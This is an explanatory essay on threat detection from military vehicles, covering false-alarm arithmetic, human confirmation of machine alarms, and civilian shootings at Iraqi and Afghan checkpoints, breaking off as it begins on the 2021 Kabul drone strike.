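# Threat Detection from Military Vehicles: Human Confirmation, False Alarms and Accountability

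## What threat detection from vehicles is and how its errors are counted

Threat detection means finding, by eye or in sensor data, an object or a person that may be about to attack. Armed forces do much of it from vehicles. Tanks carry thermal cameras, warships carry radar, drones send video to crews who may be thousands of kilometres away, and small robots carry cameras ahead of soldiers. Threat detection from vehicles also includes detecting threats that arrive in vehicles. A car packed with explosives looks much like any other car, and a soldier at a checkpoint has tospot it with poorer equipment than a tank carries. Sometimes both the detector and the possible threat are vehicles, as when a drone crew follows a saloon car through a city and tries to work out whether it holds a bomb.

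Engineers use an equally broad definition. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures*, which introduces software that finds and classifies targets in sensor data, defines a target as any object of military interest. Tanks and ships are the traditional examples, but the chapter also lists roadside bombs, commercial vehicles and "technicals", which are commercial vehicles that fighters have fitted with weapons.

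A person or system judging whether something is a threat can make a false positive, or false alarm, by taking a harmless object for a threat, or a false negative, or miss, by taking a real threat for something harmless. At a checkpoint, a false alarm can get a family killed and a miss can get the soldiers killed, so it matters how often each happens and how a second look changes that.

### From detection to action

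Sensing a possible threat and responding to it involves five steps. Detection picks something out of the background, such as a warm shape moving on a road two kilometres away. Classification assigns it to a category, such as civilian car, car bomb or missile. Confirmation is a second judgement, usually made by a person, on whether the classification is right. The fourth step is deciding what to do, and the fifth is doing it, which may mean firing, flashing a light or making a radio call. Soldiers under pressure merge these steps and sometimes skip one.

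Classification can be coarse or fine. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) gives the usual levels for ground combat: tracked or wheeled, then truck or tank, then the model of tank. Performance drops as the categories get finer. James Ratches, a former chief scientist of the US Army's night-vision laboratory, put identifying intent among the hardest tasks, because a soldier who has detected a person must also work out whether that person is hostile. Car bombs pose the same difficulty. Few civilian vehicles resemble a T-72 tank, but a camera cannot see the explosives in a car's boot or the driver's intent. Observers have to infer them from speed, route, a sagging rear axle or a driver who ignores signals, all of which can also occur when the driver is innocent.

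Human judgement can enter the chain at different points. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each particular target after the system classifies it and before the system can use force. With a human on the loop, the system runs the whole chain by itself unless a supervisor stops it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The last human judgement then comes before detection, when somebody chooses where, when and for how long to activate the weapon.

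In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes how an autonomous weapon works. Its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or some other signal, and it strikes when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user does not know in advance which object will set it off. By this definition, landmines are crude autonomous weapons, and some systems that defend tanks against incoming missiles have autonomous modes. The ICRC considers the risk to civilians lower when the profile fits only typical military objects, such as tanks or warships. A weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over is far more dangerous, because civilians flee in trucks of the same shape.

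The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers armed platforms with people on board as well as remotely operated ones. Its term "semi-autonomous" corresponds roughly to a human in the loop and "operator-supervised" to a human on the loop, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The same machine can move between categories without any change of hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission alone, as having an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on whether to engage, which puts the person back in the loop. Just Security concludes that whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on the choice to let it act.

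Aided target recognition (AiTR) is a common human-in-the-loop arrangement in which software marks possible targets in a sensor image and a person judges them. Ratches wrote in 2011 that people were still much better than software at telling targets from background but too slow, and that the aids could cut the time needed to find a target to about a tenth. A force that buys the aid for speed has to use some of the time saved to check its output, and this checking seems wasteful until the aid makes a mistake. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists human over-reliance on a system's outputs among the main risks of software that supports military decisions.

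### Counting the errors

Shelley Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, explains the counting with an imaginary machine that screens air cargo for explosives. The machine examines 10,100 items, and 100 of them contain a threat. It raises an alarm on 90 of these and misses the other 10. It also raises an alarm on 500 of the 10,000 harmless items. Engineers and operators use measures calculated from these counts.

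| Measure | How to work it out | Cargo example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | threats that raise an alarm ÷ all threats | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| False-alarm probability | harmless items that raise an alarm ÷ all harmless items | 500 ÷ 10,000 = 5% |
| Base rate | threats ÷ all items | 100 ÷ 10,100 = about 1% |
| Positive predictive value | threats that raise an alarm ÷ all alarms | 90 ÷ 590 = about 15% |

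A developer who looks at the detection and false-alarm probabilities sees a good machine. The operator who has to open the boxes sees one that is wrong in 85 alarms out of 100. Both are right, and Cazares wrote the article to explain to programme managers why the two groups quarrel over the same equipment. (The machine's silence is worth much more than its alarms. Of the 9,510 items that raise none, only ten contain a threat.)

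People who hear mostly false alarms stop paying attention to alarms. Cazares describes a warship off Bahrain in 1987 where somebody had switched off the radar-tracking system's audible alarm because the beeps bothered him. The operator was looking away when the visual warning of an incoming Iraqi jet appeared, and the attack killed 37 sailors. Ratches reports that false alarms in ground combat can be so frequent that operators turn the recognition aid off. Too many false alarms can therefore lead to a miss that a test of the machine alone would never record.

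A high detection probability also doesn't prove much by itself. As *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out, a program that declared a target at every pixel of an image would find every target. Recognition software commonly gives each object a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but produces more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots detection probability against false-alarm probability at every threshold. Better software has a higher curve, but unless the software is perfect, its users must still choose between missing more threats and getting more false alarms.

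All this assumes that someone can count the harmless things that pass without an alarm. That is easy for boxes of cargo or cars at a checkpoint, which come one at a time, but a landscape swept by a camera has no natural units to count. Cazares gives the example of a system that searches a road for buried bombs. Testers could count one correct silence for every ten metres of empty road, every metre or every centimetre, and any choice would be arbitrary. Engineers therefore report a false-alarm rate for such systems, per hour, per kilometre or per square kilometre, but rates are also hard to measure. *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that a single rock in a video can produce 30 false alarms a second, which a tester may count as 30 or as one. To verify a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, testers would have to know what was on the ground across an area nearly the size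 of Connecticut.

### Rare threats and the second check

To reduce false alarms, Cazares proposes adding a second check. In the cargo example, all 590 flagged items go on to a slower and more expensive system, which keeps the alarm on 88 of the 90 real threats and on only 20 of the 500 harmless items. Now 88 of the 108 alarms are real, or 81%, but the second check misses two more threats, bringing the total missed to twelve. Part of the improvement comes from the first machine rather than the quality of the second. The first machine has already removed most of the harmless items, so 15% of the items that reach the second contain a threat. Cazares has a machine do the second check, but the same arithmetic applies if a person examines each alarm instead.

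One threat in about a hundred items is a high base rate for a road. Suppose, for illustration, that one car in 10,000 holds a bomb and the error rates stay the same. A million cars then include 100 bombs. The machine finds 90 of them and raises false alarms on about 50,000 harmless cars, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are real. The second check leaves 88 real alarms and about 2,000 false ones, which raises the share to about 4%. About 23 of every 24 drivers whom both checks mark as bombers are therefore ordinary people. The share is this low because bombs are so rare. For half of the machine's own alarms to be real, its false-alarm probability would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%.

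These figures also assume that the confirmer judges each car afresh. If the confirmer instead accepts half of the false alarms because the machine raised them, about 25,000 false alarms remain alongside the 88 real ones, and the share of real alarms drops to about 0.35%, even though on paper every car still gets two checks, one of them by a human. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and experimenters have looked for it in users of target-recognition aids.

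The effect of each check is easier to see in odds. On this road, the odds that a car holds a bomb start at 1 to 9,999. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the car holds a bomb divided by its probability if the car is harmless. The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, for the machine's alarm and 0.98 ÷ 0.04, or a little over 24, for the careful second check. Together they multiply the odds by about 440. For the deferential confirmer the ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.50, or about 2, so the alarm and the confirmation together multiply the odds by only about 35. A confirmer who accepted every alarm would have a ratio of exactly 1, so the confirmation would not change the odds.

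The table shows the share of alarms that are real at several base rates, with the same machine throughout.

| Base rate | Machine alone | With a careful second check | With a confirmer who passes half the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.8% | 97% |
| 100 in 10,100 (the cargo) | 15% | 81% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 31% | 3.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 (the road) | 0.2% | 4% | 0.35% |

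The number of false alarms left after confirmation depends on how often the confirmer misjudges harmless cars that the machine has wrongly flagged. That error rate can be far higher than the confirmer's error rate on harmless cars in general, which is what a separate test of the confirmer would measure. Confirmation therefore helps only to the extent that the confirmer's errors are independent of the machine's.

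Deference and shared evidence can each undermine that independence. If heat haze or a load of gas cylinders produces a bomb-like image on the screen, even a sceptical person who studies the same screen starts from that misleading image. Someone who uses a different sensor, or phones a witness at the car's last stop, is less likely to make the same mistake. A similar problem arises when the crew that raised an alarm must also confirm it, because of confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

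### From the test range to the road

In a test where half of the items are threats, 95% of this machine's alarms would be real, compared with 0.2% on the road. Cazares recommends testing at half and half because it saves money, provided that the testers then recalculate the positive predictive value with a realistic base rate. The recalculation is easy because the detection and false-alarm probabilities do not depend on the base rate. Getting a realistic base rate is harder, since testers have to estimate it from past records or intelligence, and it varies with time and place.

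Calculation cannot correct the figures when the error probabilities themselves change, as they usually do in a new setting. *Definitions and Performance Measures* calls the causes of these changes "operating conditions". They include the state of the target, the type and angle of the sensor, the weather, background clutter, the software settings, and how targets and surroundings combine, as when a vehicle stands against a tree line. According to the chapter, a measured probability records performance in a controlled experiment and predicts future performance only where future data resemble the test data. Ratches writes that each ROC curve applies to one processor, one scene, one training set and one test set, and he calls this the bane of the technology.

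An experiment that Ratches reports shows that false-alarm rates can depend more on the test images than detection rates do. A recognition program found about the same share of targets in real infrared images as in computer-generated ones, but its false-alarm rates were very different. The likely reason is that false alarms come from the background, and the simulated backgrounds did not contain the same confusing patches as real ones. Backgrounds also change the most between a test range in one country and a street in another. This matters because, when threats are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mainly on the false-alarm probability. If the road machine's false-alarm probability doubled to 10%, that share would halve, whereas a drop in its detection probability from 90% to 80% would cut the share by only a ninth.

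Training data have the same weakness. Much military imagery is secret, so for years university researchers had to develop their algorithms on images of civilian vehicles on American highways, and Ratches thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to extrapolate from these to realistic military scenes. Recognition software has improved greatly since 2011, and more data have become available, but its error rates are still measured on a particular set of images.

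In war, an opponent tries to cause detection errors. Camouflage and decoys are old ways of doing this, and the ICRC adds hacking and feeding false signals to sensors, which make autonomous weapons less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. People who build car bombs choose cars that blend in. Errors are also harder to count once a system is in use, because nobody has the testers' advance knowledge of what is a threat. When a warning shot makes a car turn round, the soldiers may never learn what was in it, so if the alarm was false, it goes uncounted.

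### When to act on an alarm

Decision theory has a standard rule for acting on uncertain evidence. Count a correct decision as costing nothing. Acting is then the better choice when the probability that the car is a threat, times the cost of a miss, exceeds the probability that it is harmless, times the cost of a false alarm. Rewriting the two probabilities as odds gives the rule in its usual form. Act when

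likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

On the illustrative road, the base-rate term equals 9,999. If killing an innocent driver counts as being as bad as letting a bomb through, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio above 9,999, and even the machine and the careful confirmer together reach only 440. If a miss counts as 100 times worse, because one bomb may kill many people, the threshold falls to about 100. The machine's alarm alone, at 18, and the alarm with a deferential confirmer, at 35, are still too weak, but the two independent checks of the machine and the careful confirmer exceed the threshold. By this rule, soldiers should then fire, although about 23 of every 24 drivers they shot at would be innocent.

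Milder acts need far less evidence. A needless search delays a driver by some minutes, and if a miss counts as a million times worse than that, the bar drops to about 0.01, which even a car that raises no alarm will meet. Soldiers with enough time should then search everybody. The same reasoning supports escalation of force, a set sequence that runs from signals through warning shots to aimed fire. Mistakes in the early steps do little harm, and the driver's response to those steps provides further evidence.

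The rule depends on how much weight to give the harm from a miss and the harm from a false alarm. People dispute these weights, and the dispute is hard to settle because a miss harms soldiers and anyone near them, while a false alarm harms the driver and passengers. Armed forces choose the threshold, and the families who use the road have no say in it. A commander who answers for the lives of his troops may in good faith weigh the two harms in a way that those families would find monstrous. False alarms can also harm the force, since, as Ratches notes, firing at a false target gives away the shooter's position and invites return fire. That gives soldiers a reason to care about false alarms, but it doesn't account for the harm to the driver.

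Cazares calls for a "frank assessment" of the likelihood and consequences of both errors but does not make one in the article. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, each point on a ROC curve corresponds to a different cost ratio between false positives and false negatives. An engineer who sets the threshold for a working system has therefore already made this assessment by choosing a ratio, even if nobody wrote it down.

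### The basic duties in the laws of war

The laws of war limit this choice, and the ICRC sets out the most relevant duties. Parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and they may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means that keep harm to civilians as low as they can, call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military, and give effective warning of an attack that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions,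 a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt, and an object normally in civilian use, as most cars are, is presumed to have remained so. The Protocol's definition of an attack includes violence in defence, so these duties also apply to a soldier who fires at an approaching car. The duties fall on people, not machines, however courts later judge an individual's responsibility. The presumption has no numerical threshold. In the ICRC's view, there must be sufficient indicators in the particular situation to warrant an attack, and no formula or numerical value can replace that judgement about a person.

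## Checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan: soldiers judging approaching cars

After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American soldiers at checkpoints and behind machine guns on convoy vehicles had to tell car bombs from family cars by eye, without help from software. Their record, and the later one from Afghanistan, shows how people perform at this task on their own. Any machine that takes it over should have to do better.

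Car bombs made soldiers suspect every vehicle, because failing to stop one bomb could kill everybody at a post. A car bomb only needs to get close, and the threat of being shot does not deter a driver who expects to die. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that soldiers and police at Iraqi roadblocks expected a blast at any moment and kept their fingers on the trigger. Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, who became the second-ranking US commander in Iraq in January 2006, told Stars and Stripes, the American forces' newspaper, about a gunner near Fallujah who had just fired on a car heading for a control point. The car was full of explosives and blew up, and Chiarelli thought many people would have died if the gunner had held his fire.

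Some units' orders reflected this fear. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained the army's investigation files on shootings of civilians and summarised them case by case in *Documents received from the Department of the Army* (2007). In one case from 2005, car bombs had killed two soldiers around the base at Kalsu, and new procedures instructed troops to err on the side of personal safety at all times. In decision theory terms, the order gave more weight to the harm of missing a real threat, and so lowered the evidence a soldier needed before shooting. A patrol following these procedures came across a dump truck parked by the road at 1:45 in the morning. The soldiers lit it with a spotlight from 200 metres away, shot at its tyres, the ground beside it and its engine, and then heard screaming. Ali Salem Gaber, aged 22, died of his wounds within minutes, and a search of the truck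 turned up nothing.

### The seconds available

Escalation of force procedures were supposed to stop soldiers from killing people because of such fears. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* summarises the steps in the army's handbook. Soldiers start with horns, flash-bang devices, lights and flares. If the car keeps coming, they fire warning shots, then shoot at the tyres and engine, and aim at the driver only as a last resort. A witness in one of the army's files called the steps "the 5 S's": shout, show, shove, shoot a warning shot, shoot to kill. Each step also tests how the driver responds, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later tried to have robots run similar tests.

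The steps take time, and a fast car leaves little of it. The table gives the seconds before a car reaches the soldiers.

| Speed | From 300 m | From 200 m | From 100 m | From 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 34 | 22 | 11 | 5.6 |
| 40 mph (64 km/h) | 17 | 11 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 60 mph (97 km/h) | 11 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 80 mph (129 km/h) | 8.4 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

On 12 May 2006 an Audi passed a queue of halted traffic and approached a newly placed checkpoint at about 60 mph. According to the ACLU's summary, the troops waved red flags and fired a flare when the car was about 300 metres away, eleven seconds from reaching them at that speed. At about 100 metres one of them fired a tracer round in front of the car and then three shots into its wheels. When it came within 75 metres, they put a round into the grille and fired 14 more from a heavy machine gun. The driver died. His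 wife, who was unhurt, said they were coming home from their son's funeral and that her husband had very poor eyesight.

At 60 mph, a car covers the 25 metres between the tracer and the 75-metre mark in about one second. A driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs about 90 metres to stop from that speed. A driver who obeyed the tracer as fast as he could might therefore still have been travelling at full speed when the machine gun started firing, and the soldiers could not have told him from a bomber.

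Soldiers also have to estimate the speed, and frightened people do this badly. On 4 March 2005, American troops near Baghdad airport fired on a car carrying Giuliana Sgrena, an Italian journalist whom kidnappers had just released. They wounded her and killed Nicola Calipari, the intelligence officer who had freed her. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Dueling views of the Sgrena shooting*, the soldiers' estimates of the car's speed range from 50 to 80 mph. A car 100 metres away would reach the soldiers in 4.5 seconds at the lower speed and 2.8 seconds at the higher. The soldier who fired told investigators that he was thinking of his young daughters while he counted the seconds and tried to work out the car's speed from the distance it had covered.

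A driver's response to a warning can also be hard to interpret. On the evening of 12 October 2005, a Volkswagen drove past a checkpoint towards a team putting up barriers at a polling site. Soldiers waved and called out in Arabic through a loudspeaker, and the driver switched off his headlights. They signalled to him with a laser pointer, then fired a warning shot, and he switched on his high beams. He may have meant to show that he had understood, but the soldiers fired another warning shot, two shots into the engine and two at him, and he died. The investigating officer treated his approach as a hostile act.

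### How often the soldiers were wrong

The best-known figures come from a single Reuters report from Baghdad in June 2006 (Macdonald, 2006), which drew on two sources of unequal weight. A US military briefing document gave an average of seven Iraqi civilians killed each week in escalation-of-force incidents in 2005, or about 350 over the year. An unnamed senior military intelligence source said there had been about 4,000 such incidents that year and that less than 2% had involved an actual threat. Macdonald warned that he could not confirm the total. The next day, Democracy Now!'s *350 Iraqi Civilians Killed at US Checkpoints in '05* (2006) repeated both figures without the warning.

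The total is plausible. Chiarelli's headquarters gave Stars and Stripes an official count of about ten incidents a day over eight weeks in 2006, which would come to about 3,650 a year. An Iraqi died in about 5% of them and was injured in 11%. The 2% figure has no similar support. If it is right, American troops met fewer than 80 real threats in these incidents in a year when they killed about 350 civilians. But an incident could be no more than a flashed light, so the 2% measures how often a soldier's first suspicion was correct, not how often a decision to shoot was.

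Leaked military logs, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, cover a longer period. Staff of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism went through them by hand and found 13,963 incidents at checkpoints or involving convoys between 2004 and 2009. The logs recorded 832 deaths in these incidents, including 681 civilians and 120 insurgents. About 14% of the dead were insurgents, whereas under 2% of all incidents in the intelligence source's account involved real threats. If both figures are roughly right, the steps between the first suspicion and aimed fire removed many false alarms, as a second check should, though more than five civilians still died for every insurgent.

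Troops wrote the logs themselves, often about their own shootings, and some entries are wrong. Channel 4 News' *Iraq war files* (2010) compares a January 2005 entry from Tal Afar with photographs taken that evening. Soldiers had shot dead Hussein and Camille Hassan in the front of their car. The log described the six children in the back as unharmed, but a bullet had paralysed one of them, eleven-year-old Rakan Hassan. The logs for the early years are probably incomplete. The Bureau found 22 civilian deaths for 2004 and nearly 300 for 2005, but commanders began tracking these incidents only in July 2005, so some of the rise may reflect better records.

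The Afghan figures are smaller and worse than those for Iraq. In early 2010 a soldier asked General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander in Afghanistan, about escalation of force (full transcript in Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal*). McChrystal replied that he knew of no case in his nine months there in which troops had hurt someone in such an incident and then found a bomb or weapons in the vehicle. "We've shot an amazing number of people," he said, and many of the vehicles had carried families. *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* (Oppel, 2010) reports that the military had counted 95 shootings since the previous summer, with 30 people killed and 80 wounded. Finding no real threat in 95 shootings does not prove that the true share of threats was zero, because if the cases were independent, a share of about 3% would still produce that result about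 one time in twenty. The Afghan record is therefore compatible with the intelligence source's figure for Iraq.

### Who is missing from the counts

Most drivers who alarmed soldiers turned round or stopped, and the figures contain little about them. On the night of Calipari's death, soldiers at the same post had already turned back 15 to 30 vehicles without harm, the Christian Science Monitor reports. None of the vehicles had gone more than a few metres past the alert line, where soldiers flashed their light. Some drivers who turned away from other posts may have been bombers looking for an easier target.

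The counts also omit the bombs that soldiers missed. Channel 4 News found 13 coalition troops killed in escalation-of-force incidents in the logs, but a bomber who raised no suspicion until the explosion would presumably be logged as an attack, not an escalation. McChrystal spoke only of cases in which troops had hurt someone. Without the number of missed bombs, nobody can calculate the soldiers' detection probability, and a low share of real threats among the people they shot does not show whether they were good at spotting bombs.

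The soldiers' false-alarm probability is unknown too, because nobody counted the cars that passed without trouble. It may have been very low. If American troops met 20 million cars in Iraq in 2005, a number chosen only for illustration, about 3,900 false alarms would be a rate of 0.02%. A machine with a false-alarm probability of 5%, like the imaginary cargo scanner in Cazares's example, would have raised a million false alarms for the same cars. Because bombs are rare, a machine could score well in a trial and still do much worse than the soldiers.

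Some shootings went uncounted because soldiers did not check the cars they had fired at. On 23 March 2005, a patrol burning rubbish near Kalsu fired into the grille of an accelerating car, saw it stop and went back to work. Another patrol later found the driver dead from a bullet in the head. If nobody had come by, the first patrol might have recorded the shooting as a successful warning. Private security convoys in Afghanistan also shot civilians, and Oppel notes that the military's totals exclude those deaths.

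### What soldiers read as hostile

Gregory (2019), in *Dangerous feelings*, studied 154 of the declassified reports to see what had led soldiers to shoot. One man was wandering in a road holding a raw potato, which soldiers mistook for a grenade. Troops chased and shot another man because he had made a suspicious U-turn near a checkpoint. They killed a three-year-old boy because the taxi carrying him was moving unusually fast, and they shot a man who had fallen asleep in his rubbish truck. Inkstick's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints More Dangerous*, a summary of Gregory's research, also lists drifting into the wrong lane, avoiding eye contact, walking erratically and becoming agitated when stopped. These behaviours are weak evidence of a bomb, because frightened, tired or distracted people do all of them.

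Army investigators found that soldiers had obeyed their rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force, in 119 of the 154 cases. They found a violation in only five, and in 16 others the finding was missing or redacted. Most of the victims were civilians, but the rules allowed deadly force in self-defence against anyone who posed an imminent threat, including a person who showed hostile intent. Investigators therefore asked whether the soldier had reason to see a threat, and could clear him even if no threat had existed. They often accepted that a fast car, a tense week and a driver who ignored a light had given him enough reason.

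The investigators also had little evidence from Iraqis. Many of the ACLU's case summaries end with a note that nobody took a statement from an Iraqi witness. When journalists found survivors, their accounts sometimes differed sharply from the army's. In one log, soldiers reported using lights, shouts and warning shots before they killed Wadee Sidkin Al Kezin, who was reversing away from them. Two young men who had been in the car with him told the Bureau's team that there had been no signs or warning, and that the troops had rammed the car. The file on the driver killed by the rubbish-burning patrol contains a typed finding that the shooting was within the rules and, on the same page, a handwritten note that the patrol did not use proper escalation of force.

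In a case from October 2005, a three-vehicle patrol turned a corner at dusk and saw other American troops firing at a slow-moving car. The patrol believed it saw muzzle flashes from the car and fired too. The three unarmed men inside died. The investigating officer found no wrongdoing, reasoning that if friendly forces were already shooting at a suspected enemy, someone must have identified him. But the patrol's belief rested partly on the other troops' gunfire, so the fact that both units fired was hardly better evidence of a threat than if only one had.

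Gregory argues that clearer rules would not be enough, because soldiers often acted on feelings. Even when investigators asked only for facts, soldiers talked about gut instincts and a tense atmosphere. He thinks assumptions about race and sex shaped these feelings, so that "military-age males" looked dangerous before they did anything. The New York Sun's *Italy Blames U.S. In Death of Agent* reports that Italy's investigators into Calipari's death similarly thought tension, and possibly inexperience and stress, might have led some soldiers to react instinctively.

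The reports support Gregory's account of what soldiers noticed and how they explained their actions. They cannot show how much a driver's sex or appearance changed the chance of being shot, because that would require comparable records of cars that soldiers let pass. Some of the fear was reasonable, and some of the suspicions in the files were correct. In April 2005 a patrol fired on three men carrying a tyre beside a road, then found two artillery shells inside it. But if most drivers on a road are men of military age, seeing one at the wheel barely raises the probability that the car carries a bomb.

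### Payments, lost trust and new enemies

The leaked logs record 2,218 civilians wounded in these incidents, and the Bureau counted at least 30 children among the dead. The army offered some families money. It offered the Hassan children in Tal Afar $7,500, which Channel 4 News breaks down as $2,500 for each parent and $2,500 for the car. After Ali Salem Gaber's death in the dump truck, someone claimed for damage to the vehicle and received 10,000 Iraqi dinars, about $7 at the time.

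Such condolence payments expressed sympathy without admitting fault, and officers regularly recommended them when they found that the soldiers had done nothing wrong. The widow in the Audi was one proposed recipient. After a shooting at a demonstration in Kirkuk on New Year's Day 2006, the investigating officer recommended payments for two bystanders, one dead and one wounded. The ACLU's summary mentions no payment for the driver, whom the soldiers had killed as a suspected bomber, which suggests that mistaking a driver for a bomber could also affect decisions about compensation after his death.

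The shootings also reduced Iraqis' trust in American forces. One measurable sign was how many tips they gave. Shaver and Shapiro (2021), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, used declassified records of what Iraqis told coalition forces about insurgents. Iraqis gave less information after coalition troops accidentally killed civilians and more after insurgents did. A false alarm at a checkpoint could therefore make bombs harder to find, because neighbours who saw one being built might not report it.

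Chiarelli went further, telling Stars and Stripes, "Every time we do this we're creating more people that shoot at us." In Afghanistan, Command Sergeant Major Michael Hall, the senior enlisted man in the NATO force, agreed. Oppel reports Hall as saying that many prisoners at Bagram air base had joined the insurgency after troops shot people they knew. Prisoners have reasons to explain themselves this way, so their accounts alone are weak evidence.

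In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro used geolocated records of violence in Iraq from 2004 to 2009 to compare places and weeks with different numbers of civilian deaths. They found that insurgent violence rose after coalition forces killed civilians. It fell after insurgents killed civilians, except in Sunni areas, where the insurgency had the most support. In the 2010 version of the paper, the effect lasted less than four weeks and was strongest in mixed and highly urban districts.

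A rise in attacks that fades within a month is poor evidence that each shooting makes lasting enemies. It fits better with the fall in tips, since insurgents can attack more easily while their neighbours keep quiet. Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, looked for a slower reaction and found one in Afghanistan but not in Iraq. In Afghanistan, violence increased in the areas that had suffered the casualties. Deaths elsewhere had no effect, so they ruled out propaganda as the cause, and they concluded that protecting civilians might reduce recruitment. Chiarelli was probably right that the shootings in Iraq led to more attacks, but the evidence for his explanation, that they produced more insurgents, is better for Afghanistan than for Iraq.

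The effect in Afghanistan was large enough to matter even to a commander who cared only about his own troops. Jacob Shapiro said that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties meant one fewer attack in an average district over the next six weeks, RFE/RL reported. These studies measured civilian casualties in general, so the effect of checkpoint shootings alone could be larger or smaller.

### What reduced the shootings

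Many of the proposed remedies were cheap. In 2003 Human Rights Watch urged US forces to mark checkpoints with lights and large Arabic signs, provide interpreters and tell Iraqis how to behave. The soldiers who shot Calipari in March 2005 had put out no warning signs or speed bumps, although both were easy to carry, and nobody had trained them to run that type of checkpoint. The army's own report recommended no disciplinary action, according to JURIST's *Report on shooting of Italian agent* (2005), but it did recommend a signal that drivers would understand more easily.

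Signs and obstacles cut false alarms in two ways. They slow the car, and a driver who approaches at 20 mph instead of 60 gives the soldiers three times as long. They also make the failure to stop mean more. Suppose that one innocent driver in 100 misses a flashed light on a dark road, that only one in 1,000 misses a lit sign followed by a row of cones, and that a bomber ignores both. A car that keeps coming then multiplies the odds of a bomb by 100 at the first post and by 1,000 at the second. (The numbers are invented, but the direction is not in doubt.)

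Chiarelli also wanted gunners to count the people in each car, since few if any suicide car bombs had carried more than one person. That check might have saved the Hassans, or the seven people Marines killed in an Opel carrying eleven in Ramadi in June 2005, if the troops could see inside. Bombers who learned of the rule could have defeated it by taking a passenger. Chiarelli's command also issued lasers to attract drivers' attention without gunfire, made training videos about harmless reasons for erratic driving, and from April 2006 required an investigation of every serious casualty.

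In Macdonald's account, the military's figures for civilian deaths fell from seven a week in 2005 to four a week in January 2006 and one a week by June. According to *Rights Groups Urge US to Release Statistics on Iraqi Casualties* (2006), groups that tracked Iraqi casualties were sceptical because Chiarelli had released no detailed breakdown of the deaths. The leaked logs support a large and lasting fall, though a smaller one than was claimed at the briefing. They record nearly 25 civilian deaths a month in 2005 and 320 in the 44 months from May 2006 to the end of 2009, or about seven a month.

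The cause of the fall is hard to determine. Subtracting figures in the logs gives some 40 or 50 deaths for the first four months of 2006, or about 10 to 12 a month. Most of the drop therefore happened before the army's checkpoint handbook and compulsory investigations, which both date from April. Pressure from Chiarelli, who had arrived in January, may have worked faster than either. Several measures were introduced together while the war was changing, so the figures cannot show how many lives the signs, lasers or training each saved.

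In Afghanistan, orders to use more restraint did little at first to protect people at checkpoints. Oppel cites United Nations figures of 36 civilian deaths in convoy and checkpoint shootings in 2009, down 12% from 41 in 2008. Deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third over the same period. One likely reason is that commanders often have time to call off an air strike, whereas a gunner facing a fast car has a few seconds. By 2012, according to War on the Rocks, better training, leadership and data had helped cut total civilian deaths caused by the NATO force by 69%.

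The soldier whose question prompted McChrystal's remark suggested that units explain to local people which behaviour troops found threatening, and agree with community leaders on how each side should act. McChrystal liked the idea. He said that people who failed to respond as they were "supposed to" might never have known what was expected of them, and that a warning shot might have made them panic. He did not know whether anyone had tried the idea, although American troops had by then been in Afghanistan for more than eight years.

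## Kabul, August 2021: a drone crew and a suspected car bomb

On 29 August 2021 an American strike cell, a team that chooses targets and attacks them from the air, followed a car around Kabul on live video for eight hours, whereas a gunner at a checkpoint has a few seconds to judge a car. The team then fired a missile that killed the aid worker driving the car, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

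The cell was expecting a bomb. Three days earlier ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, where American troops were evacuating people before withdrawing from the country. General Kenneth McKenzie, whose command ran the operation, said in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021) that the cell and the commanders at the airport received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike, some of which contradicted what the drones showed. He said a recurring detail in the reports was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla in its next attack.

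### What the tip was worth

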